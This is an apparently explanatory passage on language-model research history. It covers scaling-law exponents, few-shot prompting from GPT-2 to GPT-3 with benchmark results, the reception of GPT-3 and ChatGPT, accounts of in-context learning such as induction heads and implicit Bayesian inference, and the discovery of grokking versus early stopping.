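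Another explanation starts from the fact that a few patterns in language are very common and many are rare. Marcus Hutter analysed a simple model of this kind in 2021, and Eric Michaud and colleagues later extended the idea to neural networks. Suppose that the nth most common pattern appears with a frequency proportional to n^−(1+α), that the number of patterns a network can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, and that it must see a pattern a fixed number of times to learn it. Then the exponent for parameters is α and the exponent for data is α / (1 + α), which is always smaller.

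The correction to Hoffmann's constants changes how well this precise prediction fits the data. Hoffmann's original exponent for parameters, 0.34, implies an exponent of 0.25 for data, fairly close to the 0.28 the group reported. Besiroglu's exponent for parameters, 0.35, implies 0.26 for data, but the measured value is 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. The simplest version of the theory therefore fails on the same training runs that had seemed to support it.

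## Few-shot learning from a prompt: predictions before GPT-3 and what it did

A scaling law predicts a language model's loss, but the loss doesn't show whether the model can translate a sentence or add two numbers. In 2019, researchers who wanted a model to do a task like these almost always trained it on that task.

### A labelled dataset for every task

Before GPT-3, researchers usually took a pretrained model, such as Google's BERT from 2018, and fine-tuned it on labelled examples. Brown and colleagues put the typical number at thousands to hundreds of thousands per task. CoQA, a benchmark of conversational questions about a passage, has more than 127,000 questions with answers. A team that also wanted a summarizer needed another dataset and another round of fine-tuning.

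Fine-tuning worked very well. The post *GPT-3 a disappointing paper* recalls that BERT was obviously a better way to use labelled data and that people adopted it quickly. The popularity of fine-tuning shows that it gave the best scores. It also implied a prediction that a model would do a task badly, or not at all, without training on it, but people could have chosen fine-tuning for its scores without thinking every alternative was hopeless.

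### GPT-2 without fine-tuning

In February 2019, Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reasoned in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that ordinary web pages already contain demonstrations of many tasks. For example, a page may quote a French sentence and then give the English. A model that predicts such pages well has to translate. They trained GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on about 8 million web documents and tested it on several tasks without fine-tuning.

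OpenAI's researchers prompted GPT-2 to summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after the text. Its summaries scored 21.4 on a measure of word overlap with human summaries, compared with 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article and 31.6 for the first three sentences. Without the "TL;DR:", GPT-2's score fell to 15.0.

GPT-2 also translated poorly. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, it scored 5 from English into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. From French into English it scored 11.5, while the best system trained without paired translations scored 33.5. The researchers were surprised it did even this well, because they had removed non-English pages from the training data and later found only 10 megabytes of French in it. GPT-2 correctly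 answered 4.1% of the factual questions in the Natural Questions benchmark, compared with 30% to 50% for systems that could look up documents.

Of these tasks, GPT-2 did best on CoQA, where it scored 55 without fine-tuning, compared with about 89 for people. That matched or beat three of the four baseline systems trained on CoQA's 127,000 examples. But GPT-2 often relied on simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage.

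Radford's group had put solved examples in the prompt for translation and factual questions. They called the results "zero-shot" because no parameters changed, but today people would call this few-shot prompting. The technique was published 15 months before GPT-3, with results that gave people little reason to use it.

Radford and colleagues called GPT-2's performance "still far from use-able" in practice, but speculated that a language model with enough capacity would begin to infer and perform the tasks demonstrated in its training text. OpenAI's 2019 announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, described the model's reading, translation and summarizing as "rudimentary". Based on the scores, OpenAI still thought such tasks could benefit from training without labels, "given sufficient (unlabeled) data and compute". These statements got the direction right, but Radford's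 group planned to fine-tune GPT-2 next, so they were not predicting the end of fine-tuning.

### "Three plus five equals"

The linguists Bender and Koller made the clearest published prediction of failure. Their 2020 paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. In an appendix, they gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" and collected five continuations. Four gave wrong answers (seven, six, ten and five), and the other turned into a story with no answer. They concluded that the problem was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2, and, we would argue, any pure LM". They used "LM" (language model) to mean any system trained only to predict text, which includes GPT-3.

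Bender and Koller used a public website that they had accessed on December 9, 2019. They presented their paper at a conference on July 7, 2020, after Brown and colleagues had published the GPT-3 paper on May 28. The latest access date in Bender and Koller's references is April 15, so they had probably finished writing before GPT-3 appeared. Their claim therefore seems to be a real forecast, even though readers saw it only after GPT-3's results were published. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, their paper won the award for the best paper on the conference's theme.

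Bender and Koller's argument defines meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which is outside language. Text contains only the expressions. They imagine an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two English speakers on separate islands. It learns to predict their replies so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of them in small talk. Then the other speaker, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus can't help because it has never connected the word "stick" to a stick. They add that more text would not solve the problem, because people keep having new things to say and the octopus would have to memorize infinitely many replies.

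They treated arithmetic as another external world that words must be connected to. But the correct continuation of a sum is also text, so a model could learn "eight", or even a procedure for adding, from regularities in what people write, whether or not it has learned what a number is. The forecast about sums therefore doesn't follow from the thesis about meaning, and a model that adds correctly doesn't refute the thesis.

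Few test scores could refute Bender and Koller's conclusion. They discuss translation systems trained only on separate texts in two languages. If such systems ever matched those trained on paired translations, they write, the result would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggest it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. They also allow that a cue such as "tl;dr" might be enough to make a language model summarize text successfully.

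The sentence about arithmetic may also be a milder claim, about only the language models of the day. The word "current" supports that reading, but the rest of the paper is about what is possible in principle, which favors the stronger one. The milder claim was also out of date by the time of the conference.

### How a few-shot prompt works

Suppose the programmer with the film reviews has access to GPT-3 and sends it this text:

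```
Review: I laughed the whole way through. Verdict: positive
Review: Two hours I will never get back. Verdict: negative
Review: The lead actor is superb. Verdict: positive
Review: I walked out before the end. Verdict:
```

If the model gives "negative" a probability of 60% and "positive" 10%, "negative" counts as its answer. Brown's group scored most multiple-choice tasks in roughly this way, by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers.

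Unlike in fine-tuning, no parameters change. The three reviews affect the answer only because they are part of the text from which the network calculates its prediction, just as the start of a sentence affects how it is likely to end. If she sends the fourth review again on its own, the first three no longer affect the answer. Another user can translate German with the same 175 billion parameters a moment later.

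Brown and colleagues used the term few-shot learning for prompts with several solved examples, usually between 10 and 100. GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at once, which limited how many examples would fit. One-shot prompts had one example, and zero-shot prompts had only an instruction or question. On some benchmarks, the group used slightly more labelled examples than the prompt contained, because they tried several prompt lengths on a separate labelled set and kept the best.

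In one informal test, researchers asked GPT-3 to use an invented word in a sentence. After some examples with other made-up words, they defined "screeg" as swinging a sword at something. GPT-3 wrote about people who "screeghed at each other for several minutes" and then went outside for ice cream. The spelling is odd, but GPT-3 had used a new verb in the past tense after a single definition.

### Arithmetic

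Brown's group trained eight models, from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, to see how performance depends on size. They gave every model 2,000 problems of each arithmetic type and counted only exactly correct answers. The few-shot prompts each contained 50 solved problems.

| Problem | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, one-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | 13-billion-parameter model, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
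| Two-digit addition | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100% | 55.5% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 58.0% | 86.4% | 98.9% | 52.4% |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% | 8.4% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 48.3% | 78.7% | 94.2% | 9.2% |
| Four-digit addition | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% | 0.4% |
| Five-digit addition | 0.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% | 0.05% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 27.4% | 29.2% | 7.1% |

The "two-digit" problems used numbers from 0 to 99, so they included sums as easy as three plus five. GPT-3 got every addition right with examples in the prompt and about three quarters right without any. Bender and Koller's test had no examples, so the second figure is the fairer comparison, and it is enough to show that their forecast was wrong.

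But their observation about GPT-2 was sound. They had used a version with 774 million parameters, half the size of the largest GPT-2. Brown's model with 760 million parameters got only 0.7% of two-digit additions right without examples and 3.5% with 50, so anyone who tested a model of that size in 2019 would have seen almost no sign of arithmetic.

GPT-3 could have memorized the answers, so the group searched its training data for the three-digit problems. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. The search covered only two ways of writing each problem, but some of GPT-3's mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also suggest that it was calculating rather than recalling answers.

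GPT-3's addition did not generalize well to longer numbers, however. Its accuracy fell from 80% with three-digit numbers to 9% with five-digit numbers, whereas a person who can reliably add three-digit numbers can usually add five-digit ones with some care. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) tested smaller GPT-style models whose training data are public and found that they did better on problems with numbers that appeared more often in those data. High scores on small numbers may therefore partly reflect how often those numbers appear in the training data.

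### Comparison with fine-tuned systems

Brown's group also tested GPT-3 on standard benchmarks, where most of the best earlier scores belonged to fine-tuned systems.

| Benchmark | GPT-3, few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| SuperGLUE (eight language tasks) | 71.8 | 89.0 |
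| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 29.9 | 44.5 |
| RACE-h (high-school reading exams) | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| ANLI, round 3 (does one text imply another?) | 40.2 | 48.3 |
| WiC (is a word used in the same sense twice?) | 49.4 | 76.1 |

The TriviaQA result is the most impressive, because the earlier record belonged to a fine-tuned system that could also search 21 million documents. On SuperGLUE, GPT-3 was far behind the leader but beat a fine-tuned BERT, which scored 69.0. BERT had trained on 125,000 labelled examples, while GPT-3 used 32 per task. But GPT-3 had about 500 times as many parameters as BERT, so it needed much more computing.

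GPT-3 did much better than GPT-2 wherever the two can be compared. The score on CoQA rose from 55 to 85, and the score on French-to-English translation rose from 11.5 to 39.2 BLEU. Size doesn't explain all of the gain in translation, because about 7% of GPT-3's training text was in languages other than English, while OpenAI had tried to remove such text from GPT-2's training data.

On some tasks GPT-3 did little better than guessing. In WiC, the model must decide whether a word, such as "outfitter", has the same meaning in two sentences, and guessing scores 50%. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings, and none worked well. On the first two rounds of ANLI, which has three possible answers, GPT-3 scored 36.8% and 34.0%. Both benchmarks involve comparing two pieces of text. The group suggested that GPT-3 may be bad at this because it processes text only from left to right, while BERT can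 use the words on both sides. GPT-3 also restored only 0.4% of words spelled backwards, even after 100 examples.

Some of GPT-3's good scores may be inflated. OpenAI's researchers had tried to remove benchmark questions from the training data, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. They rescored each benchmark without the suspect questions, and most scores changed little. The score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, fell by 3 points, so they marked that result as doubtful.

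The LAMBADA result bears on another doubt about scale, which Yonatan Bisk and eleven co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, published in April 2020. They noted that a recent doubling of model size had raised the best LAMBADA score by only 1.5 points and, as Brown's group quotes them, concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 was ten times larger than the previous record holder, or a little over three doublings, so their figure implies a gain of about 5 points. Without examples, GPT-3 gained 8, somewhat better than that trend. Examples in a fill-in-the-blank format, which made it clear that the answer had to be a single final word, added 10 more. Bisk's group had been roughly right about the gain from size alone but had not allowed for the gain from a better prompt.

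### Larger models gained more from examples

Brown's group reported that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grew with model size. In the table, "symbol removal" means recovering a word such as "succession" from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". Each pair of numbers gives the zero-shot score, then the few-shot score.

| Parameters | Natural Questions | Symbol removal | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
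| 125 million | 0.6%, 1.7% | 0%, 0.1% | 42.7%, 22.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.4%, 9.7% | 0%, 4.2% | 63.6%, 57.0% |
| 13 billion | 7.8%, 21.0% | 0.9%, 27.3% | 72.5%, 81.3% |
| 175 billion | 14.6%, 29.9% | 8.3%, 67.2% | 76.2%, 86.4% |

A growing gap between few-shot and zero-shot scores doesn't prove that larger models use examples better. On Natural Questions, the gap widens from 1 point to 15, but the few-shot score is between two and three times the zero-shot score at every model size. The gap could grow because both scores rise.

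LAMBADA is better evidence, since the few-shot prompt made the smaller models worse and the larger ones better. Part of this effect is due to the fill-in-the-blank format, which the zero-shot prompt didn't use. But the one-shot prompt did use it, and going from one example to fifteen still lowered the accuracy of a 350-million-parameter model from 47.1% to 40.4% while raising GPT-3's from 72.5% to 86.4%. The symbol removal task also supports this, because words scrambled in this way are unlikely to be common on web pages, and GPT-3 could rarely recover them until it had seen examples.

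But examples in the prompt made almost no difference at any model size on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most plausible ending to a story or set of instructions.

### Who had expected it

OpenAI's researchers had the strongest claim to having expected few-shot learning to improve. In addition to the 2019 statements about GPT-2, Brown and colleagues wrote in the GPT-3 paper that it was plausible that learning from examples in the prompt "might show similarly strong gains with scale" as the loss had. This is weaker evidence than the earlier statements because they published the hypothesis together with the results that supported it. OpenAI had also spent far more compute on GPT-3 than on GPT-2, but the scaling laws alone could have justified that. Brown and colleagues also warned that scaling up pure text prediction was "likely to hit limits".

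None of these statements included a score, and researchers could not have reliably predicted one from the GPT-2 results. On Natural Questions, GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many questions correctly as a model one thirteenth its size. Radford's group described scores as rising by roughly the same number of points each time model size was multiplied by a given factor. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, answered 30% correctly. Extending that rule to GPT-3's size gives about 10%, and extending a power law through the same two scores gives about 87%.

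Earlier research on meta-learning, or learning to learn, gave a more general reason to think that few-shot learning was possible. Researchers in this field train a network on many small tasks so that it gets good at learning new ones. Brown's group considered their method closest in structure to RL², a system from 2016. Training changes RL²'s parameters slowly, over many tasks. On a new task, the parameters stay fixed and the network adapts through the internal values it carries from one step to the next.

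RL² and similar systems showed that a network could learn something new without changing its parameters, but their designers had chosen the training tasks for that purpose. GPT-3 was trained to predict text that people had written for other reasons. Radford's group said they were partly inspired by a small precedent for this, a 2018 report by Liu and colleagues that a model trained to write Wikipedia articles had also learned to translate names between languages.

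## Few-shot learning: how researchers took in GPT-3 and how they now explain it

Brown and colleagues submitted the GPT-3 paper to NeurIPS in 2020, and its four reviewers disagreed about how surprising it was. The first wrote that a network's ability to do language tasks without fine-tuning was "definitely novel and in my opinion unforeseen", and recommended the paper for the best paper award, which it later won. The second found the method impressive but "not novel per se", because GPT-2 had used it. The third couldn't decide whether such models reasoned or the tests were too weak to tell. The fourth thought the paper deserved acceptance but called the gains "not that surprising", since OpenAI had used more data, parameters and computing power.

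The first reviewer was surprised that prompting worked so well. The fourth was judging a different result, that a bigger model beat a smaller one, and found it unsurprising. But the fourth reviewer also asked whether the improvement would continue with a thousand times as many parameters, so even they didn't find the trend obvious enough to extend. Their review also complains about heavy media coverage, so they had already seen other people's excitement.

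### "A disappointing paper"

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) reacted earlier, posting "GPT-3: a disappointing paper" in late May, right after the release. He was an enthusiastic user of GPT-2 and had built a chatbot on it. He thought GPT-2 had been a real advance because it showed how powerful very large Transformers were when people didn't yet know this, while GPT-3 showed the same thing with bigger numbers.

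He also doubted that GPT-3 learned much from its examples. On SuperGLUE, the set of eight language tasks, the first example helped but further ones added little. He thought arithmetic was a bad test of learning, because a model that can already add needs very few solved sums to recognize the task. "What information is conveyed by example #50 that wasn't already known by example #49?" he asked. He was more impressed that GPT-3 could use invented words, and puzzled that OpenAI had tested this only six times.

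In the comments on nostalgebraist's review, a reader called dxu asked him what he would have predicted about a model with 175 billion parameters. dxu wrote that if he had no clear prediction, his review was only hindsight bias. nostalgebraist answered that he would have expected better text prediction, similar gains on other tasks with or without fine-tuning, and a large remaining lead for fine-tuned models on most tasks. dxu considered this a trivial prediction that existing trends would continue to some unknown degree.

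The objection is fair, because the answer came after the results and contains no scores. But nobody could have reliably predicted scores from GPT-2's results. The answer also follows from trends that were public beforehand, and GPT-3 did trail fine-tuned systems on most benchmarks. dxu didn't point to any forecast of their own either. Another commenter, who was more open about having been unsure, had suspected that some hidden catch would stop the easy progress. The paper raised their confidence from about 60% to 90% that language models could be scaled up.

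During the same argument, nostalgebraist did make a real forecast, though nobody scored it. He expected that, as a tool for people, fine-tuning would "always be preferred" to few-shot prompting. In his experience, spending a few days preparing labelled data for a problem worked better than anything he could do without it. In a later review of his own post, probably from early 2022, he stood by most of his criticism but said that OpenAI's decision to sell access to GPT-3 had "blindsided" him. He had read the benchmark scores carefully and was roughly right about them, but he had wrongly assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting as a practical technique.

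### An enthusiast and two sceptics

Even some people who believed in scale had doubted that it would keep working. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern argued that GPT-3 supported the view that intelligence could come from simple networks trained at enormous scale. Gwern admitted having thought, despite the published scaling laws, that results from other large models suggested the curves "had started to bend", and that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. The admission is believable because it weakens Gwern's claim to foresight. Gwern also knew of no one who had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear at the scale they did.

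Gwern complained that the paper had met with "remarkably little interest from researchers", and noted that by late October no other group had trained a comparable model. That is weak evidence of indifference, because five months is a short time to fund and train one. Companies did so within two years, although Gwern had thought an arms race unlikely.

Public interest in GPT-3 rose in July 2020, about two months after OpenAI published the model's scores. OpenAI had begun letting selected outsiders try it through an API, a service to which their programs could send prompts. MIT Technology Review summed up the reaction in the headline *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*.

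The psychologist Gary Marcus had warned in 2018 that deep learning might be approaching a wall. On August 22, 2020, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a sceptical assessment, *GPT-3, Bloviator*. They gave GPT-3 short stories to continue. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with stained trousers wear a bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns correlations between words "and nothing more".

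OpenAI had refused them access, so a colleague ran their tests. Their full record, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), lists 157 tests, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. All six examples in the article were failures. They had designed the tests to be hard and dropped any that a game built on GPT-3 answered sensibly, so they rightly called the totals "essentially meaningless". The tests show that GPT-3 made absurd mistakes, but not how often it would make them in ordinary use.

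Their better argument is that GPT-3 is unreliable. When they rewrote the grape juice story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 gave the correct answer, that the drink was safe. But a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which wording to trust. A few-shot prompt has the same weakness, since someone has to choose its wording and examples.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* later tried the six published examples on a newer version of GPT-3 and scored it at 4.5 out of 6. For a table that was too wide for a doorway, the newer model suggested taking off the legs, while the original had suggested sawing the door in half. The post attributes the improvement to the model's size, but OpenAI had also changed how it trained the model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The improvement still shows that these mistakes were poor evidence of a permanent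 limit.

### What waited for ChatGPT

In 2025 Quanta Magazine published an oral history based on interviews with 19 current and former NLP researchers. They were recalling events from up to eight years earlier, so they probably remembered what they did more reliably than what they had expected.

Sam Bowman, then at New York University, remembered a "background assumption" in the years before GPT-3 that Transformers wouldn't get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. That fits what several prominent researchers said publicly between 2017 and 2019. Christopher Potts of Stanford recalled that he set out to expose GPT-3 as a "party trick" by asking it logic questions, then had to admit to his group that it was much more. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on the subjects of his recent students' dissertations. He felt he could reproduce five years of a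 student's work in a month, and called the experience a "career-existential crisis".

R. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, remembered the GPT-3 paper as something everyone had just read and was gossiping about. Gwern, writing at the time, complained instead that researchers had barely reacted. They may both be right, since researchers can discuss a paper at length without changing their work. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern went further and recalled that the "consensus" in May 2020 had been that the paper was disappointing. The comments under nostalgebraist's post don't support this, since many readers defended the paper.

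In the second half of 2020, GPT-3 began to change research practice, but only for people with access, who could try a new task by writing a few lines of text, without a labelled dataset. Anna Rogers of the IT University of Copenhagen recalled giving up on making another benchmark because testing a company's private model felt like "product testing for free". According to Bowman, people frowned on papers that were mainly about GPT-3 because researchers had to pay for access and couldn't inspect the model.

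The field changed more widely after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI said that many problems researchers were working on disappeared "in a day". McCoy recalled that entire types of research became uninteresting or impractical for academics. At a leading NLP conference the following week, people asked whether it would be the last one. At the AI company Hugging Face, Nazneen Rajani's manager told her that the company had fired some of the research team and that the rest had to either pretrain models or turn them into instruction-following systems like ChatGPT.

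Neither Callison-Burch nor Gwern predicted ChatGPT, though Callison-Burch felt that GPT-3 had prepared him for it. In 2022 Gwern forecast that the large technology companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let people use their models directly, and later called this "the most important wrong prediction" in the essay. Gwern attributes ChatGPT's success to a somewhat improved model and a more convenient website. If that is right, the field finally changed mostly because of ease of use.

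ChatGPT also changed what people meant by prompting. Someone who wants a film review classified can just ask, without supplying solved examples. Developers still fine-tune models, but now to follow instructions in general, and most users never fine-tune a model for their own task.

### Induction heads

GPT-3's parameters stay fixed while it reads a prompt, so researchers had to explain how examples in the prompt could improve its answers. One explanation is a mechanism involving attention heads, the components of a Transformer that find relevant earlier tokens and copy information from them. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue a repeated pattern. The Anthropic group included Tom Brown and Jared Kaplan, who had led the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers respectively.

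Suppose a story contains "Mrs Dursley" and later the word "Mrs" again. At the first "Dursley", a head in an early layer records that the preceding word was "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, looks for a position with that record. It finds "Dursley" and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. This works for any pair of words, including pairs that never appeared in training.

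Olsson and colleagues measured how much earlier text helps a model predict the next token by comparing its loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Early in training, the loss was lower on the 500th token by less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, the difference jumped to about 0.4, so the model typically gave the right token a probability 1.5 times as high at the later position. Induction heads formed in the same period. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models got better at predicting repeated names such as "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because they now predicted "Dursley" after "Mrs".

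The group then tested whether the heads caused the improvement. Standard one-layer Transformers never showed the jump. They can't form induction heads, because the mechanism needs two heads in sequence. When the group changed the design so that each position also carried information about the previous token, one-layer models showed the jump too. In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit from earlier text.

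They had no such removal tests for their largest models, only a correlation based on about 15 snapshots of training. Copying exact repetitions is also not enough for few-shot learning. In the programmer's prompt, both "positive" and "negative" have followed the word "Verdict:", so an exact match doesn't favor either. The group suggested that larger models match text more loosely, so they could match "I walked out before the end" to "Two hours I will never get back" and copy that review's verdict. They reported examples of the same heads doing this abstract matching.

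Olsson's group measured about the same benefit in models of very different sizes, whereas larger versions of GPT-3 gained much more from examples than smaller ones did. The group noted that larger models already predict the 50th token better, so the same further reduction in error may be harder to achieve. Even so, induction heads alone don't explain why GPT-3 succeeded at tasks where smaller models given the same prompts failed.

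### Working out which task it is

Another explanation is that the examples mostly tell the model which of its existing abilities to use. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use this prompt:

```
Albert Einstein was German
Mahatma Gandhi was Indian
Marie Curie was
```

GPT-3's most likely next word is "Polish", although "a physicist" would also make sense. During pretraining, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading in order to predict what comes next. Xie's group argued that it treats a prompt in the same way and combines its predictions for each possible task:

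p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, prompt) · p(task | prompt)

The sum runs over all possible tasks. Suppose a model initially gives "state the nationality" a 20% chance and "state the occupation" an 80% chance, and each example is five times as likely under the nationality task. The probability of that task rises to 56% after one example, 86% after two and 97% after three. This would answer nostalgebraist's question, since the fiftieth example would add almost nothing. But GPT-3 got noticeably more three-digit additions right with fifty examples than with one, which is hard to explain if examples only identify the task.

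A few-shot prompt differs from ordinary text, since a biography doesn't jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's name. Xie and colleagues proved that a model can still infer the task from enough examples if each example provides more information about the task than the jumps obscure. The proof assumes that a simple random process generated the training text and that the model has learned it perfectly.

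They tested the idea on about 10 million tokens of artificial text with five hidden "concepts", each with its own rules for which token follows which. Small models got better at the prompts as the number and length of the examples grew. They failed when the training text had only one concept, or when the prompts were built from concepts they had never seen. A 16-layer Transformer scored 85% and a 12-layer one 81%, although both predicted ordinary text equally well, so how well a model predicted text didn't fully determine how well it used examples. LSTMs scored 96%. Standard LSTMs have no attention heads, so induction heads can't be the only way for a network to learn from a prompt.

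Later work has disputed both the failure on new concepts and the comparison with Bayesian inference. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reports that other researchers found Transformers could handle classes of functions absent from their training. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models break a rule any Bayesian learner must follow when the order of the examples carries no information. If such a learner gives the next review a 70% chance of being positive, that figure should stay at 70% on average after the learner generates some verdicts itself and adds them to the prompt. Real models may therefore only approximate Bayesian inference.

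### Examples with the wrong answers

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), Sewon Min and colleagues replaced the correct labels in few-shot prompts with random ones. In the programmer's prompt, "I laughed the whole way through" might be labeled "negative". Random labels barely lowered the scores of 12 models, including GPT-3, on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. The models benefited more from seeing which labels were possible, what kind of text to expect and how to format the answer.

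This supports the view that examples help a model identify a task it can already do. It also counts against the idea that the model mainly copies the verdict of the most similar review, because random labels would then have badly hurt its performance. However, when there are only two possible labels, random ones are still right about half the time. In a 2023 study, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google reversed every label. Small models' answers changed little, while large models tended to answer according to the reversed labels. Larger models can therefore learn a rule from the prompt even when it contradicts what they learned in training. In 2020 nostalgebraist had proposed a similar test that required GPT-3 to learn made-up versions of arithmetic.

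Some researchers have compared learning from a prompt to temporary training, in which the network's internal calculations imitate the updates that fine-tuning would make to its parameters. The review *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) cites this idea along with the work of Xie and Min. It also cites a 2025 paper by Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues that tries to explain why different experiments have found different strategies. They trained Transformers on mixtures of artificial tasks and found that a model could either match a prompt to a task from its training or work out a new task from the examples. The model's choice depended on how well each strategy predicted the training data and how complex each was to learn.

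## Grokking: generalization long after the training data were memorized

Developers usually use early stopping to decide when to end a neural network's training. They keep some examples, called a validation set, out of training and stop when the network's error on them starts to rise. The programmer with the film reviews could reserve 100 of her 800 training reviews for this and check the network's error on them every few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

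### The rule and its early doubters

Prechelt's *Early Stopping* (1998) gave the standard statement of the early stopping rule. The researcher splits the training data in two, trains on one part, and periodically checks the error on the other. The researcher stops training as soon as that error is higher than at the previous check, and keeps the weights from the previous check. Reed and Marks's textbook *Neural Smithing* (1999) also told readers to stop when they observed the minimum error.

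Prechelt knew that real error curves are messier than this. The curve for one of his networks had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400. But waiting helped little, since the best minimum, at epoch 205, was only 1.1% better than an early one at epoch 45. Across 1,296 training runs, versions of the rule that stopped later lowered the error by about 4% on average and took about four times as long. These results implied that once validation error had been climbing for a long time, further training would bring a small gain at most. Prechelt had little chance of finding an exception, because he ended every run by epoch 3,000.

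Some researchers already suspected that people stopped training too soon. Networks seemed to generalize worse when each update used a large batch of examples. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, traced this to the smaller number of updates and closed the gap by adapting the training schedule. Karpathy (2019), in *A recipe for training neural networks*, advised practitioners to leave their networks training. The same year, Nakkiran and colleagues showed that test error can fall a second time late in training. These researchers had reason to expect that a network that already worked fairly well would improve, but none of them described one that went from guessing to near-perfect answers.

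### A thousandfold delay

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, described a network that generalized long after it had memorized its training data. They had presented an earlier version of the paper at a workshop in 2021. They trained the network on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 90 + 10 is 3.

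There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible sums of this kind. The group trained a network on some of them and tested it on the rest, a task they compared to filling in a Sudoku. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 11 comes just before 12. The network was a two-layer Transformer with about 400,000 parameters, far more than the number of answers to memorize.

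Their most dramatic example used division, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. They trained the network on half of the 9,312 problems, and it got nearly all of these right in under 1,000 updates. Its accuracy on the other half stayed near 1%, the same as guessing, until about 100,000 updates, and became nearly perfect only after close to a million. The loss on that half rose from about the 100th update to about the 100,000th before it fell. Anyone who followed Prechelt's rule would have stopped training soon after the loss began to rise and concluded that the network could not learn division.

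The delay shrinks as the network gets more training data. On a task that involved combining two rearrangements of five objects, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the possible problems, each percentage point less data raised the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. Going from 30% to 25% would therefore make that time five to eight times as long. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose almost together. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalized within 100,000 updates, even when it trained on 95% of the possible problems.

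Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss. It helped more than anything else the group tried, requiring less than half as much data as most of the alternatives. The group left it out of the division run to emphasize how late generalization can begin.

Power and colleagues wrote that practitioners were used to seeing "small improvements" in accuracy after the validation loss stopped falling. They wrote this after seeing their own result, but their description agrees with Prechelt's 1998 measurements. People were surprised by how large the improvement was in grokking and how long it took to arrive.

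### Accounts of the discovery

The paper's main text presents the long runs as ordinary planned experiments. Power gave a different account at a conference in San Francisco in September 2022, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*. The team had seen its network overfit, as expected. "And then one day, we got lucky," Power said. "And by lucky, I mean forgetful." The person training the network had gone on vacation without stopping it, and automatic tests showed the rest of the team that it had begun to generalize. Communications of the ACM's *Training Neural Networks to Grok* reports only that the researchers accidentally left the model to train for much longer than usual.

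These accounts are compatible, since the group could have repeated an accidental run on purpose. But the vacation story is a recollection from the year after the workshop, and it may have been embellished, as stories of lucky accidents often are. If it is accurate, the team would have missed the effect by following its normal practice. That would be better evidence of what they expected than Power's remark, in the same talk, that the result was "weird".

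### Addition on a circle

When Power's group plotted the weights of networks that had learned modular addition, the numbers tended to form circles. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained why in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer Transformer with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113, then studied its weights to find out how it computed its answers.

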